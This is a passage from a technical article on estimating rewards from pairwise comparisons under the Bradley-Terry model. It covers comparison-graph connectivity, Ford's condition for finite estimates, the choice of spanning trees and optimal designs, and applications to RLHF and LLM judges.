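Two reward vectors give the same log-odds exactly when their difference $v$ is in the *null space* of $M$, the set of vectors satisfying $Mv = 0$. Each row of this equation requires the two entries of $v$ for a compared pair to be equal, so $v$ must be constant on each connected component but can differ between components. The null space therefore has one dimension per component.

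On the path, the null space consists of the multiples of $(1,1,1,1)$, which shift all four rewards equally. Deleting the middle row leaves only the A–B and C–D comparisons. The null space then has two dimensions and is spanned by $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, so the rewards of A and B can shift together independently of those of C and D.

For $n$ alternatives and a comparison graph with $c$ components, $M$ has rank $n - c$. Leaving only one free constant requires rank $n - 1$, so $M$ needs at least $n - 1$ rows, one for each compared pair. A spanning tree reaches this minimum.

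Statisticians often work with the *graph Laplacian*, $M^\top M$, which has the same null space as $M$. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, explain this null space by analogy with a connected electrical network, where adding a constant to all voltages leaves every current unchanged. The second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian is positive exactly when the graph is connected, and it is larger when the graph is harder to cut in two. It is 0.59 for the path on four answers and 4 when judges compare all six pairs.

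### Counting pairs and constants

A dataset usually contains many strata. If stratum $k$ has $n_k$ alternatives, it needs at least $n_k - 1$ compared pairs. With $K$ strata and $N$ alternatives in all, the minimum is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(n_k - 1) = N - K,$$

and one constant per stratum stays free. A thousand prompts with four answers each have 4,000 rewards. Three thousand well-chosen pairs determine them up to 1,000 constants. Comparing every pair would take 6,000 pairs and leave the same 1,000 constants, since only comparisons between strata could remove any of them.

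Even a large number of comparisons can leave some reward differences unidentified if the pairs are badly chosen. If judges compare only two of the four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, each prompt's graph has three components (the compared pair and two single answers). One constant per component remains free, for a total of 3,000.

Choosing pairs at random is wasteful for the same reason. Of the 20 ways to choose three of the six pairs among four answers, 16 are spanning trees and four are triangles that leave one answer out. Any four pairs connect the graph. With 100 answers, 99 well-chosen pairs are enough, but 228 random pairs connect the graph only about 40% of the time. Random graphs typically become connected when the share of pairs included is $(\log n)/n$, which is 228 pairs here. Connecting the graph with 99% probability takes about 450 random pairs.

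These figures count distinct pairs, not *labels*, the individual judgements that people make. Ten thousand labels on A–B and ten thousand more on C–D give no information about the difference between A and C. The 3,000 pairs in the example are enough to identify the differences within each prompt, but estimating those differences precisely takes many labels per pair. If the rewards in every pair differed by 1, estimating each difference with a standard error of 0.1 would take 509 labels per pair, or about 1.5 million in total.

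### Ford's condition for finite estimates

The theorem concerns exact probabilities. With a finite number of labels, a connected graph is still necessary for a unique maximum likelihood estimate, but it is not sufficient. The judges' preferences define a directed graph, with an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if at least one judge preferred $i$ to $j$. Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are finite and unique, apart from the common constant, exactly when this graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that one can get from any alternative to any other by following arrows. Bong and Rinaldo also credit Zermelo with a proof in 1929.

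This condition is equivalent to the first section's condition on splits into two groups. If a route of arrows leads from every alternative to every other, then every split has arrows crossing it in both directions. Conversely, if no route leads from $i$ to $j$, then the group made up of $i$ and everything reachable from it excludes $j$. No arrow leaves this group, so none of its members ever beat an alternative outside it.

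If no member of a group was ever preferred to an outsider, lowering all the group's rewards by the same amount makes every recorded loss to an outsider more probable and leaves the probabilities of all other choices unchanged. The likelihood keeps rising as the rewards fall, so no finite rewards maximize it. (If the group was never compared with outsiders, the likelihood stays flat and the estimate is not unique.) Neither problem arises when the directed graph is strongly connected. If some reward gaps grow without limit, the alternatives separate into a high group and a low group, and at least one judge preferred a member of the low group to a member of the high one. The probability of that choice tends to zero, and so does the likelihood of the whole sample, so the maximum lies at finite gaps.

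This result does not depend on the normalization. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves this for any constraint that sets a weighted sum of the rewards to zero, provided the weights do not sum to zero.

In a spanning tree, each alternative in a compared pair must beat the other at least once, because that pair is the only link between two groups of alternatives. A tree with $n-1$ edges therefore needs at least $2(n-1)$ labels, and usually many more. With 20 labels per pair, the path from A to D meets the condition 99.4% of the time, but the star centred on A meets it only 57% of the time, mainly because D often beats A in all 20 judgements. With exact probabilities, both trees identify the same differences. In a graph with cycles, the condition can hold even when a pair's labels are unanimous, because a route through other alternatives can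 supply the missing arrow.

Comparing more pairs does not always give finite estimates of the reward gaps. When a labeler ranked four responses for InstructGPT, the ranking produced all six pairwise comparisons, but the higher-ranked response won every one. If each response had its own free reward, maximum likelihood would push the gaps to infinity. A reward model is less prone to this because it scores the responses to all prompts with the same weights, so it cannot freely widen the gaps at one prompt.

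When Ford's condition fails, some differences may still have finite estimates. Suppose judges compare answer A with each of B, C and D, and make no other comparisons. A and B each win some of the comparisons between them, but C and D beat A every time. The estimated difference between A and B is finite, while the estimates for C and D relative to A go to infinity. The difference between C and D is unconstrained, because the likelihood approaches its upper limit whichever of the two is further ahead. On the page of a research project on paired comparisons, Whelan describes an efficient method for sorting pairs into these cases, so that the analyst can calculate only the well-defined ratings.

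Adding half a win to each side of every compared pair handles unanimous pairs by creating arrows in both directions, so any connected graph then gives finite estimates. It doesn't help with a disconnected graph. A penalty on the squared size of the rewards also handles unanimous pairs, and it gives a unique answer even for a disconnected graph, but the relative level of the components then comes entirely from the penalty. If judges compare only A with B and C with D, and labels are plentiful, a weak penalty gives A, B, C and D rewards of about −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. B and D appear to be equally good, although nobody compared either of them with an answer from the other pair. Analysts who use a penalty should check that the graph is connected, because the software will return a plausible ranking even if it isn't.

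### Predicting whether the estimates will be finite

Ford's condition depends on outcomes, so the analyst cannot check it before collecting labels. Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that does not depend on the outcomes. Take the Laplacian and weight each compared pair by its share of all labels times $p(1-p)$, which is small for lopsided pairs. Let $\lambda_2$ be the second-smallest eigenvalue of the result. For $n$ alternatives and $m$ labels in total, if

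$$\lambda_2 \ge \frac{2\log n}{m},$$

then Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt n$.

This bound is useless for four answers, because it only limits the failure probability to $2/\sqrt4 = 1$. For 100 alternatives whose rewards differ by at most 3, with the labels spread evenly over all pairs, the inequality requires about 10,100 labels, a little over two per pair. The bound then guarantees a failure rate of at most 20%, which is very loose. Each alternative is in about 200 comparisons and loses each one with probability at least 0.047, so the chance that a given alternative goes undefeated is below 0.01%. The bound is more useful for sparse or irregular graphs, where checking alternatives one at a time would miss whole groups that never lose to the rest.

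For a fixed number of alternatives, the difference between the two conditions disappears as data accumulate. Han and colleagues note that the maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true rewards if the graph is connected and the number of labels on every edge grows without limit. In every compared pair, each alternative then eventually beats the other at least once.

### When only the best action matters

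Often the analyst does not need every reward. A path of comparisons between B and D is enough to learn the difference between their rewards, so the analyst can leave out any answer not on that path. A developer who wants to find the best answer to each prompt might hope to get by with fewer comparisons in a similar way.

*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) studies this problem for *offline* learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of comparisons. The learner must choose the best of several actions in each of several states. Its *simple regret* is the average amount by which the rewards of its chosen actions fall short of the best ones. The reward of action $i$ in state $k$ is $\langle\phi(k,i),\theta\rangle$, a sum of known features $\phi(k,i)$ with unknown weights $\theta$.

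Their coverage condition says that for every state $k$ and every pair of actions $i$ and $j$ in it,

$$\phi(k,i) - \phi(k,j) \in \operatorname{Span}\{\phi(k',i') - \phi(k',j') : \text{judges compared } i' \text{ with } j' \text{ in state } k'\}.$$

Every difference in features must be a linear combination of differences that judges have compared. If each action has its own free reward, its feature vector has a single 1 in a position no other action uses, and comparisons in one state don't help identify rewards in another. The condition then holds exactly when the comparison graph in every state is connected.

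The same requirement applies when the goal is only to find the best action. Chen and Tan show that data covering the difference between the best action and each of the others also cover every other pair, because subtracting one of these differences from another gives the difference between two inferior actions. If coverage fails, no algorithm can push the regret to zero in all cases. They prove this by constructing a second set of weights that produces exactly the same choices but reverses the order of the best action and one of the others.

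When the only comparisons among the four answers are A–B and C–D, rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for A, B, C and D fit the labels as well as rewards of 4, 5, 2 and 3. D is best under the first list, 2 above B, and B is best under the second, 2 above D. An algorithm that picks D has a regret of 0 under the first list and 2 under the second, and picking B swaps these. Picking A or C gives a total regret of 4. So the two regrets add up to at least 2 for any algorithm, however many labels it has. The developer can leave out an answer only if they know from other information that it isn't the best, and can leave out a whole state only if that state never comes up.

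#### What features can replace

Shared features can reduce the number of pairs that must be compared. Suppose an answer's reward is the sum of 1 if it is friendly and 2 if it is correct. A is neither, B is only friendly, C is only correct and D is both, so their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The analyst knows which features each answer has but not the weights 1 and 2. Comparing A with B reveals the weight on friendliness, and comparing A with C reveals the weight on correctness. These two pairs determine D's reward relative to the others, even though no judge compared D with anything.

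Comparing A with B and C with D is still not enough. Both pairs differ only in friendliness, so both comparisons measure the same weight, and the weight on correctness stays unknown. A comparison at a different prompt, between two answers that differ only in correctness, would determine it. A comparison at one prompt can therefore determine reward differences at another, provided the weights are the same at both.

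*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the feature differences span the whole parameter space, so the data determine every weight. Chen and Tan need only the directions that affect a choice between actions in the same state, so the weight on a feature that never differs within a state, such as the topic of the prompt, can remain unknown.

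Features reduce the comparisons required only if they replace the separate reward for each alternative. Fang and colleagues point out that if the model includes both, the separate rewards can account for the features' effects. The analyst then still needs a connected graph, plus an extra constraint to separate the two effects. Replacing the rewards with features avoids this, but the predictions for D in the example above are wrong if friendliness counts for less in a correct answer than in an incorrect one.

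#### Fewer labels for the same pairs

Looking only for the best action does reduce the number of labels. An error in an estimated reward matters only if it is large enough to make another action look best, and the probability of such an error falls exponentially as labels accumulate. Chen and Tan prove that the regret of their algorithm, RL-LOW, is at most $\exp(-n/(C H))$ for sufficiently large $n$, where $n$ is now the number of labels and $C$ depends only on the bound on rewards. Earlier results gave a worst-case rate of about $1/\sqrt n$. The hardness $H$ is the largest value of

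$$\frac{\gamma_{k,i}}{\Delta_{k,i}^2}$$

over all states and all actions other than the best. Here $\Delta_{k,i}$ is the gap between action $i$ and the best action in state $k$, and $\gamma_{k,i}$ measures how noisily the data determine that gap. They also prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $H$ in general.

RL-LOW estimates a reward gap as a weighted sum of observed log-odds, with weights that minimize a measure of variance. If the comparison graph is a tree and each action's reward can vary independently, the only possible combination is the sum along the path from the connectivity proof. Then $\gamma$ is the sum of $1/N$ over the edges of that path, where $N$ is the share of all labels that an edge receives.

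On the path from A to D with equal shares, $\gamma$ is 3 for C, 6 for B and 9 for A. Dividing by the squared gaps of 1, 4 and 9 gives 3, 1.5 and 1, so $H$ is 3 and C is the hardest to tell from D. If A–B, B–C and C–D receive labels in the ratio 3 : 5 : 15, all three values become 1.53 and $H$ falls by almost half. The analyst would have to know the rewards to choose this ratio in advance, but a rough guess about which answers are clearly worse could still achieve some of the reduction. Every edge still needs some labels. The calculation also leaves out the extra noise in lopsided pairs, which Chen and Tan absorb into the constant $C$.

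A simulation of RL-LOW used two states with ten actions each and five shared features, with labels spread evenly over all 90 pairs. RL-LOW did worse than an earlier likelihood-based method on small datasets and better above about 150 labels. At that point each pair has only about two labels, far too few to estimate its log-odds separately. The shared features make so few labels usable because the learner estimates five weights instead of 18 separate reward differences. However, human preferences may not follow the linear model exactly, as the simulated rewards did.

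In language modelling, the responses in the dataset usually come from an existing model, which may rarely produce the responses a better model would favour. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of any method that relies on such a fixed dataset. The bound depends on how well the model that produced the responses covers the behaviour the developer wants. If that coverage is poor, collecting more labels on the same kinds of response reduces the error only slowly. The remedy in the title, on-policy learning, is to have judges compare new responses generated by the model being trained.

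## Choosing a spanning tree of comparisons

All 16 spanning trees on A, B, C and D determine the same reward differences if the choice probabilities are known exactly. But when the differences are estimated from a finite number of labels, with the same number for each compared pair, the worst tree has nearly three times the average error variance of the best.

### How errors add up along a tree

The reward differences on a tree's edges can vary independently, and each label concerns a single edge. The likelihood therefore splits into one factor per edge, and maximum likelihood inverts the link on each edge separately. The estimated reward difference for any other pair is the sum of the estimates along the only path between the two alternatives.

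Labels on different edges are independent, so the variances add as well. With $m$ labels per edge,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_j - \hat r_i) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e \text{ on the route from } i \text{ to } j} \frac{1}{\lambda_e}, \qquad \lambda_e = p_e(1-p_e).$$

The *weight* of an edge is $\lambda_e$, which is 0.25 for two equally good answers and 0.197, 0.105 and 0.045 for reward gaps of 1, 2 and 3. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) describes this structure as a *tree metric*, a distance equal to the sum of the edge lengths along the path between two points. The length of an edge is $1/(m\lambda_e)$, so a larger gap makes a longer edge.

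The average variance over all pairs also depends on how many routes use each edge. If removing an edge leaves $s$ alternatives on one side and $n-s$ on the other, the edge lies on the routes of $s(n-s)$ pairs. For $n=4$, every edge in a star lies on three routes, while in a path the two outer edges lie on three each and the middle edge lies on four.

### Star against path

The table compares the star centred on A with the path from A through B and C to D. Each entry is a variance multiplied by $m$.

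| Pair | Equal rewards: star | Equal rewards: path | Rewards 0, 1, 2, 3: star | Rewards 0, 1, 2, 3: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| A and C | 4 | 8 | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| A and D | 4 | 12 | 22.1 | 15.3 |
| B and C | 8 | 4 | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| B and D | 8 | 8 | 27.2 | 10.2 |
| C and D | 8 | 4 | 31.7 | 5.1 |
| **Average** | **6.0** | **6.7** | **18.4** | **8.5** |

When the four rewards are equal, all edges have the same length, so only the number of edges on a route matters. The longest route has two edges in the star and three in the path, so the star does slightly better.

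When the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the path compares only answers that are one unit apart. The star has to compare A with D, and that edge adds 22.1 to the variance of three of the six pairs, which is about 60% of the star's average variance. Giving the A–D edge more labels, using the best division of the same total, lowers that average only from 18.4 to 16.8.

For evenly spaced rewards, the two trees have the same average at a spacing of about 0.34. Much of the star's disadvantage comes from having the worst answer at its centre. A star centred on B has gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and an average of 9.8, not far above the path's. Its average is lower than the path's when the spacing is below about 0.64.

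### The sorted path as a maximum spanning tree

A path does well only if it visits the answers in order of reward. The path C–A–D–B, the example from the connectivity proof, has gaps of 2, 3 and 2 and an average of 24.3, the worst of all 16 trees.

Among all spanning trees, the *sorted path*, which joins each alternative to the next one up in reward, maximizes both the smallest weight and the product of the weights. To prove this, we number the alternatives in increasing order of reward and consider any spanning tree.

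1. Suppose the tree lacks the edge between some neighbours $k$ and $k+1$. Add it. This creates a cycle.
2. The new edge crosses from the group $\{1,\dots,k\}$ to the group $\{k+1,\dots,n\}$, so the cycle must contain another edge that crosses back.
3. That other edge joins an alternative no better than $k$ to one no worse than $k+1$. Its gap is at least as large as the new edge's, so its weight is no greater. Remove it.
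4. The result is again a spanning tree. One weight has been exchanged for another at least as large, so neither the smallest weight nor the product has fallen.

The edge removed in step 3 never joins two neighbours, because the only neighbours on opposite sides of that split are $k$ and $k+1$. Each exchange therefore brings the tree one edge closer to the sorted path, so the tree becomes that path after at most $n-1$ exchanges.

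The proof requires only that an edge's weight fall as its reward gap grows. It does not extend to the average variance, which also depends on how many paths use each edge. When all rewards are equal, all trees tie on both measures the proof covers, but the star has the smallest average variance.

### D-optimal designs

The second measure corresponds to *D-optimality* in experimental design. A *design* divides a fixed number of labels among the pairs, and a D-optimal one maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. For this model, that matrix is the graph Laplacian with each edge weighted by its share of the labels times $\lambda_e$, and with one alternative's row and column removed. The volume of the joint confidence region for the rewards is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so a larger determinant means a smaller region.

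For a tree, the determinant is the product of the edges' label shares and weights. It is largest when the shares are equal, and trees then differ only in the product of their weights $\lambda_e$. This product is 0.0076 for the sorted path and 0.00093 for the star centred on A, so the star's confidence region has nearly three times the volume.

*The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) proves that a design using only $n-1$ pairs (a *saturated* design) can be D-optimal among designs with any number of pairs only if its graph is a path. With four alternatives, the four stars are never optimal, and each of the 12 paths is optimal for some rewards.

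Their proof removes alternatives one at a time until four remain and then rules out the star with computer algebra. Kahle and colleagues looked for a short certificate that the star's conditions contradict one another but did not find one. The exchange argument is shorter. For any other tree, the sorted path has at least as large a determinant and a different information matrix. The logarithm of the determinant is strictly concave, so a design halfway between the two has a strictly larger determinant than the other tree, which therefore cannot be D-optimal. The sorted path is thus the only saturated design that can be D-optimal.

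Even the sorted path is not always optimal. The condition that Kahle and colleagues derive is, for every pair $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{ij}} \;\ge\; \sum_{e \text{ on the route from } i \text{ to } j}\frac{1}{\lambda_e}.$$

The condition holds when $m$ labels on the direct comparison would give at least as large a variance as the route along the path. The running example narrowly fails it, because a direct comparison of A and C has a variance of $9.5/m$ and the route through B has $10.2/m$. For evenly spaced rewards, the condition holds once the spacing reaches about 1.06. Below that, a design that gives some labels to a pair outside the path has a larger determinant, but its graph has cycles.

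Kahle and colleagues track how the best design changes for four rewards of 0, $b/2$, $b$ and $5b/4$ as $b$ grows. At $b = 0$, the best design spreads labels evenly over all six pairs. It uses five pairs from about $b = 1.4$, four from about 2.1, and only the three on the sorted path from about 2.9. As $b$ tends to infinity, an even spread over all six pairs needs twice as many labels as the path.

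### Many alternatives in a narrow range

There is less reason to use the sorted path when many alternatives have rewards within a narrow range. If all $n$ rewards are equal, the average variance over pairs is $8(n-1)/(nm)$ for a star and $4(n+1)/(3m)$ for a path. As $n$ grows, the path's average variance increases without limit, while the star's stays below $8/m$.

Suppose 100 answers have rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 3. The sorted path compares only near-ties, but the route between two answers crosses about 34 of them on average, and the average variance of an estimated difference is about $135/m$. For a star centred on an answer in the middle of the range, the average variance is about $9.6/m$. The sorted path still has the larger determinant, so D-optimality is a poor guide for an analyst who wants the difference between a typical pair of answers. A hundred sampled responses to one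 prompt are probably more like this case than the running example.

A result by Alsan, Prasad and Tan (2017) seems to favour the path here too. In *Lower Bounds on the Bayes Risk of the Bayesian BTL Model*, they give each strength (the exponential of a reward) a gamma prior and derive a lower bound on the *Bayes risk*, the smallest average error that any estimator can achieve under that prior. They prove that, among all trees with the same total number of labels, this bound is largest for the star and smallest for the path, which they call a chain. They conclude that a chain leads to a lower mean squared error.

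That conclusion does not follow from the bound. A lower bound can be smaller for one tree without the risk itself being smaller. This bound also depends on the graph only through the number of comparisons in which each alternative takes part. For squared error it is proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (a + n_i)^{-1/n},$$

where $n_i$ is half the number of comparisons that involve alternative $i$ and $a$ is a parameter of the prior. The product favours an even spread of comparisons over alternatives, which a path nearly achieves and a star does not. With plentiful labels, the star's bound exceeds the path's by only 7% for four alternatives, and the ratio approaches 2 as $n$ grows. Nothing in the formula represents the build-up of error along a long route. Comparing only A with B and C with D would give the lowest value of all, since every alternative then takes part equally often, although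 the graph is disconnected.

Alsan and colleagues also computed a second bound, of the Cramér-Rao type, for 10 and for 100 alternatives. The chain ranked below a random tree, which ranked below the star, and they conjecture that this order holds in general for large samples. This result is also about a bound, and the errors are in strengths instead of rewards. The variance formula is the better guide to reward differences because it applies to them directly when labels are plentiful.

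### Searching for a good tree

*Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) treats the choice of tree as a learning problem. The goal is to learn the reward of every action in every state, including states that an agent behaving optimally rarely visits, because a complete reward function can carry over to a new agent or a changed environment.

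#### Queries and bases

A task has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ stages, and the reward of an action may differ between stages. A *query* asks a person to choose between two trajectories. A set of queries is *sufficient* if its choice probabilities are consistent with exactly the same rewards as the choice probabilities for all pairs of trajectories. A *basis* is a sufficient set of the smallest possible size.

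Drago and colleagues assume that the learner can build any trajectory it likes, including two that differ at only one stage. Each query can therefore compare two state-action pairs at that stage. All $SA$ state-action pairs at a stage form one stratum, and a basis consists of a spanning tree for each stage. In a real environment, some of these trajectories may be difficult or impossible to produce, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

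Drago and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least $H(SA-1)$ queries when each query returns the exact choice probability. Connecting the $SA$ state-action pairs in a graph takes at least $SA-1$ edges, and this minimum applies to each of the $H$ stages. For three states, three actions and five stages, that is 40 queries. The number is this small because rewards add up over stages. If each trajectory could have its own arbitrary value, the learner would have to include all $9^5 = 59{,}049$ trajectories in its queries.

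For a *query chain*, their name for a path, one linear system per stage gives the rewards:

$$\begin{pmatrix} Q \\ e^\top \end{pmatrix} r = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma^{-1}(p) \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the earlier system relating log-odds to rewards through the incidence matrix (here $Q$), with a last row added to set one reward to zero. If the chain is A–B, B–C, C–D, the log-odds are each −1, and the last row sets D's reward to zero, then the rewards of A, B, C and D are −3, −2, −1 and 0.

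The task would be harder if judges never erred, because their choices would reveal only the order of the rewards and the learner would have to sort them. Drago and colleagues show that a learner that fixes its queries in advance would then need all $HSA(SA-1)/2$ pairs in the worst case, or 180 in the example with 40 rewards, while one that adapts its queries to the answers would need on the order of $HSA\log_2(SA)$. They also show that leaving out one necessary query can cause an error as large as the whole range of rewards.

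#### The index of a basis

Real judges return single choices, so the learner has to repeat each query and estimate its probability. Drago and colleagues measure the quality of a query set by its *index*,

$$V(Q) = \min_{\text{queries in } Q} p(1-p),$$

the smallest edge weight. They state that the sorted chain has the largest index $V_*$, which is the first half of the exchange argument. In the running example $V_*$ is 0.197.

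They then bound the labels needed to bring the estimated rewards of one stage within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true ones, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The linear system can magnify errors in the log-odds by a factor of at most $2SA/\pi$. Dividing the permitted error among the pairs therefore gives a tolerance for each log-odds of

$$\frac{\pi\,\epsilon}{2SA\sqrt{SA-1}}.$$

Near a probability $p$, that tolerance corresponds to an error in the probability about $p(1-p)$ times as large. A standard concentration inequality then gives the number of repetitions. Over all stages, when rewards are not too large, the total is at most of order

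$$\frac{S^4A^4H\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,V(Q)^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors.

The bound overstates how many labels are needed. For the sorted path on four answers, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof give about 67,000 labels per pair, while the variance formula gives an estimate of roughly 400. The square on $V(Q)$ also exaggerates the effect of choosing a bad tree, because the variance of a log-odds estimate grows only with $1/V$. Replacing the sorted path with C–A–D–B multiplies the bound by 19 but the average variance by only 2.9.

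#### The elimination algorithm

The learner does not know $V_*$ or the order of the rewards. The algorithm that Drago and colleagues propose, $\lambda$-SQE (Successive Query Elimination), finds a tree whose index is close to the best. Its parameter $\lambda$ sets how close and is unrelated to the edge weights. For each stage it works as follows:

1. Start with every pair of alternatives.
2. In each round, ask for one label on every remaining pair and update the observed shares.
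3. Compute a confidence interval for each choice probability, and from it an upper and a lower limit for $p(1-p)$.
4. Build the best tree according to the lower limits. To do so, go through the pairs from the smallest weight upwards and delete each one whose removal leaves the graph connected.
5. For every pair outside this tree, build the best tree that must contain it, using the upper limits. If even this optimistic tree has a smaller index than the tree from step 4, discard the pair.
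6. Stop when only $SA-1$ pairs remain, or when the best optimistic index is at most $1+\lambda$ times the best pessimistic one.

Step 4 computes a maximum spanning tree, so with exact probabilities and unequal gaps it returns the sorted path.

The number of labels depends on how clearly each pair $q$ is inferior. Let $\Delta_q$ be $V_*$ minus the largest index of any tree that contains $q$. For one stage, Drago and colleagues bound the number of labels by a quantity of order

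$$\sum_q \min\left\{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta_q^2},\; \frac{(2+\lambda)^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2V_*^2}\right\},$$

again apart from logarithms. With $\lambda = 0$ only the first term applies, and it grows without limit if some pair is almost as good as those in the best tree. Accepting a slightly worse tree avoids this.

In the running example, $\Delta_q$ is 0.151 for A–D and 0.092 for A–C and B–D. If the observed shares stay close to the true probabilities and $\delta$ is 0.05, the algorithm discards A–D after about 830 rounds and the other two pairs after about 2,000. Finding the sorted path at this $\delta$ then takes nearly 11,000 labels. The same number of labels on the star centred on A, without a search, would give a typical standard error of 0.07. With $\lambda = 1$, the search would stop after about 590 rounds and 3,500 labels.

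The full procedure, SERE, runs the search and then collects more labels on the chosen tree. Drago and colleagues prove that, for a suitably small $\lambda$, it needs on the order of $S^4A^4H\ln(1/\delta)/(\epsilon^2V_*^2)$ labels in total, the same order as a learner given the best tree from the start. The constant factors may differ greatly, however, and the search is worthwhile only when an analyst needs much more precision than sorting the alternatives requires.

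Their simulations suggest that a coarse search is enough. They generated random tasks with 9, 25 or 49 state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, 3 or 5. At $\lambda = 1$, the average index of the chosen tree was within about 3% of the best. With 9 state-action pairs and rewards up to 5, reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 raised the average number of rounds from about 4,600 to 191,000. With 49 pairs and rewards up to 1, even $\lambda = 0.1$ took only 2,500 rounds, because the best tree for these tasks consisted almost entirely of ties.

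#### Is it a flaw to favour near-ties?

Drago and colleagues find the preference for near-ties suspicious because one would expect clear preferences to be more informative to the learner. They suggest that the opposite result may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model for this task.

The suspicion seems only partly justified. A clear preference reveals more about the *order* of two alternatives, since a few labels settle it. But the task is to measure the distance between them, and twenty unanimous votes for D over A put almost no upper limit on how far D is ahead. As under the logistic link, the information in one label falls as the gap grows under the probit link, from 0.64 at a gap of zero to 0.44 at one probit unit and 0.13 at two.

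The index also understates how many labels near-ties require, because it takes more near-tied pairs to span the same reward difference. If the analyst wanted only the difference between A and D, using all $3m$ labels on that pair would give a variance of $7.4/m$, about half the sorted path's $15.3/m$. For a fixed number of labels, going through an answer halfway between two others reduces the variance only when their gap exceeds about 3.3. The sorted path is the best choice in the running example because its three edges help estimate all six differences.

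The doubt is more serious when judges deviate from the model. If an irrelevant feature shifts the log-odds of all three comparisons between A and D by 0.1 in the same direction along the path, the total error is 0.3, and collecting more labels does not reduce it. On a long chain of near-ties, such shifts could be larger than the true reward differences.

### Choosing a tree before knowing the rewards

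The best tree depends on the rewards, which the analyst is trying to estimate. Statisticians call a design *locally* optimal when it is best only for particular values of the unknown quantities. The next table shows how much worse the chosen tree is in the running example when the analyst guesses the rewards wrong.

| Tree | Average variance times $m$ |
|---|---|
| Sorted path | 8.5 |
| Star centred on B or C | 9.8 |
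| Sorted path with A and B, or C and D, exchanged | 11.4 |
| Sorted path with B and C exchanged | 12.9 |
| Uniformly random spanning tree (average) | 15.3 |
| Star centred on A or D | 18.4 |
| Path C–A–D–B | 24.3 |

If the analyst has no idea of the order, a star is slightly better than a path, since a star with a random centre averages 14.1 and a path in random order averages 15.7. The theorem about optimal paths therefore doesn't justify arranging alternatives in an arbitrary line. If the analyst can guess one answer of middling quality, that answer is a good centre, because the resulting star has only 16% more variance than the sorted path and requires much less knowledge. The P2R interface takes its centre from a random policy, which is likely to produce a poor trajectory, so its star resembles the one centred on A.

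Kahle and colleagues recommend a *screening experiment*, a small first round of labels that gives approximate rewards. The analyst then looks up the best design for those values. For language-model responses, scores from an older reward model could replace this first round without requiring new labels. Errors about close neighbours do limited damage, as the table shows.

A fully adaptive scheme updates its choice of pair after every label. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studies such schemes for marking essays, where teachers pick the better of two essays. The schemes keep a probability distribution over the qualities of all essays and select the next pair by its expected benefit to the ranking. In simulations, choosing pairs by the uncertainty of the outcome recovered the ranking best when judges were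 fairly consistent. With very noisy judges, a rule designed to separate the estimated qualities did better. These results concern rankings, and a scheme that ranks well may still estimate differences in quality badly.

Jayasinghe and colleagues warn that adaptive selection can bias the estimates, because the choice of pairs depends on earlier outcomes. They cite the assessment researcher Tom Bramley's criticism that adaptive marking inflates its own reliability scores. Their proof that the estimates converge relies on *ε-greedy exploration*, in which the scheme sometimes picks a pair at random instead of the one that looks best. In a two-stage procedure, the analyst can avoid this bias more simply by using the first round only to choose the tree and estimating the rewards from fresh labels. Luck in the first round can then lead to a worse tree but cannot bias the estimates.

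### Random trees and language-model judges

Another response to the circularity is to repeat the comparisons on randomly drawn trees. The method in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* does this to detect unreliable reasoning. A language model generates five solutions to a problem. In each trial, the researchers draw a spanning tree on these solutions uniformly at random and ask the same model to judge the tree's four pairs. They then fit BTL rewards and convert them into a distribution over the solutions that gives more weight to those with higher rewards.

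Each trial has only one label per edge, so the researchers keep the estimates finite by subtracting a penalty of half the sum of squared rewards from the log-likelihood. They chose this weight after a test in which stronger penalties reduced performance and weaker ones made little difference.

The researchers derive two signals from the trials. The first is the average entropy of the distributions, which is high when several solutions look about equally good within a trial. The second is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus that average, and it is high when the ranking changes from trial to trial. They interpret the second as instability in the model's reasoning.

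Part of that instability comes from the choice of tree, though. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge ranks A, B, C and D from worst to best. On the sorted path, the penalized fit gives them rewards of −0.41, −0.06, 0.06 and 0.41. On the star centred on A, it gives −0.78, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.26, so B, C and D tie. The two trials produce different distributions even though the judge's preferences are the same. Using the same set of trees for every problem, or pooling the labels from all trials into one fit, would help separate the judge's inconsistency from the effect of the tree.

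The signal still has some practical value. On competition mathematics problems, adding the second signal to a measure of disagreement among final answers raised DeepSeek R1's selective-prediction score from 0.923 to 0.936. This score is higher when a signal better identifies which answers to trust. But on questions that mainly require looking up facts, a combined signal lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.839 to 0.742.

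## What comparisons beyond a tree add

When judges compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, the analyst can estimate the reward difference between A and D only by adding the three estimated gaps. If judges also compare A with D directly, the analyst has a second estimate of the same difference. Averaging the two estimates reduces the error. Checking whether they agree tests the model, because under BTL they should differ only by sampling noise.

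### Effective resistance

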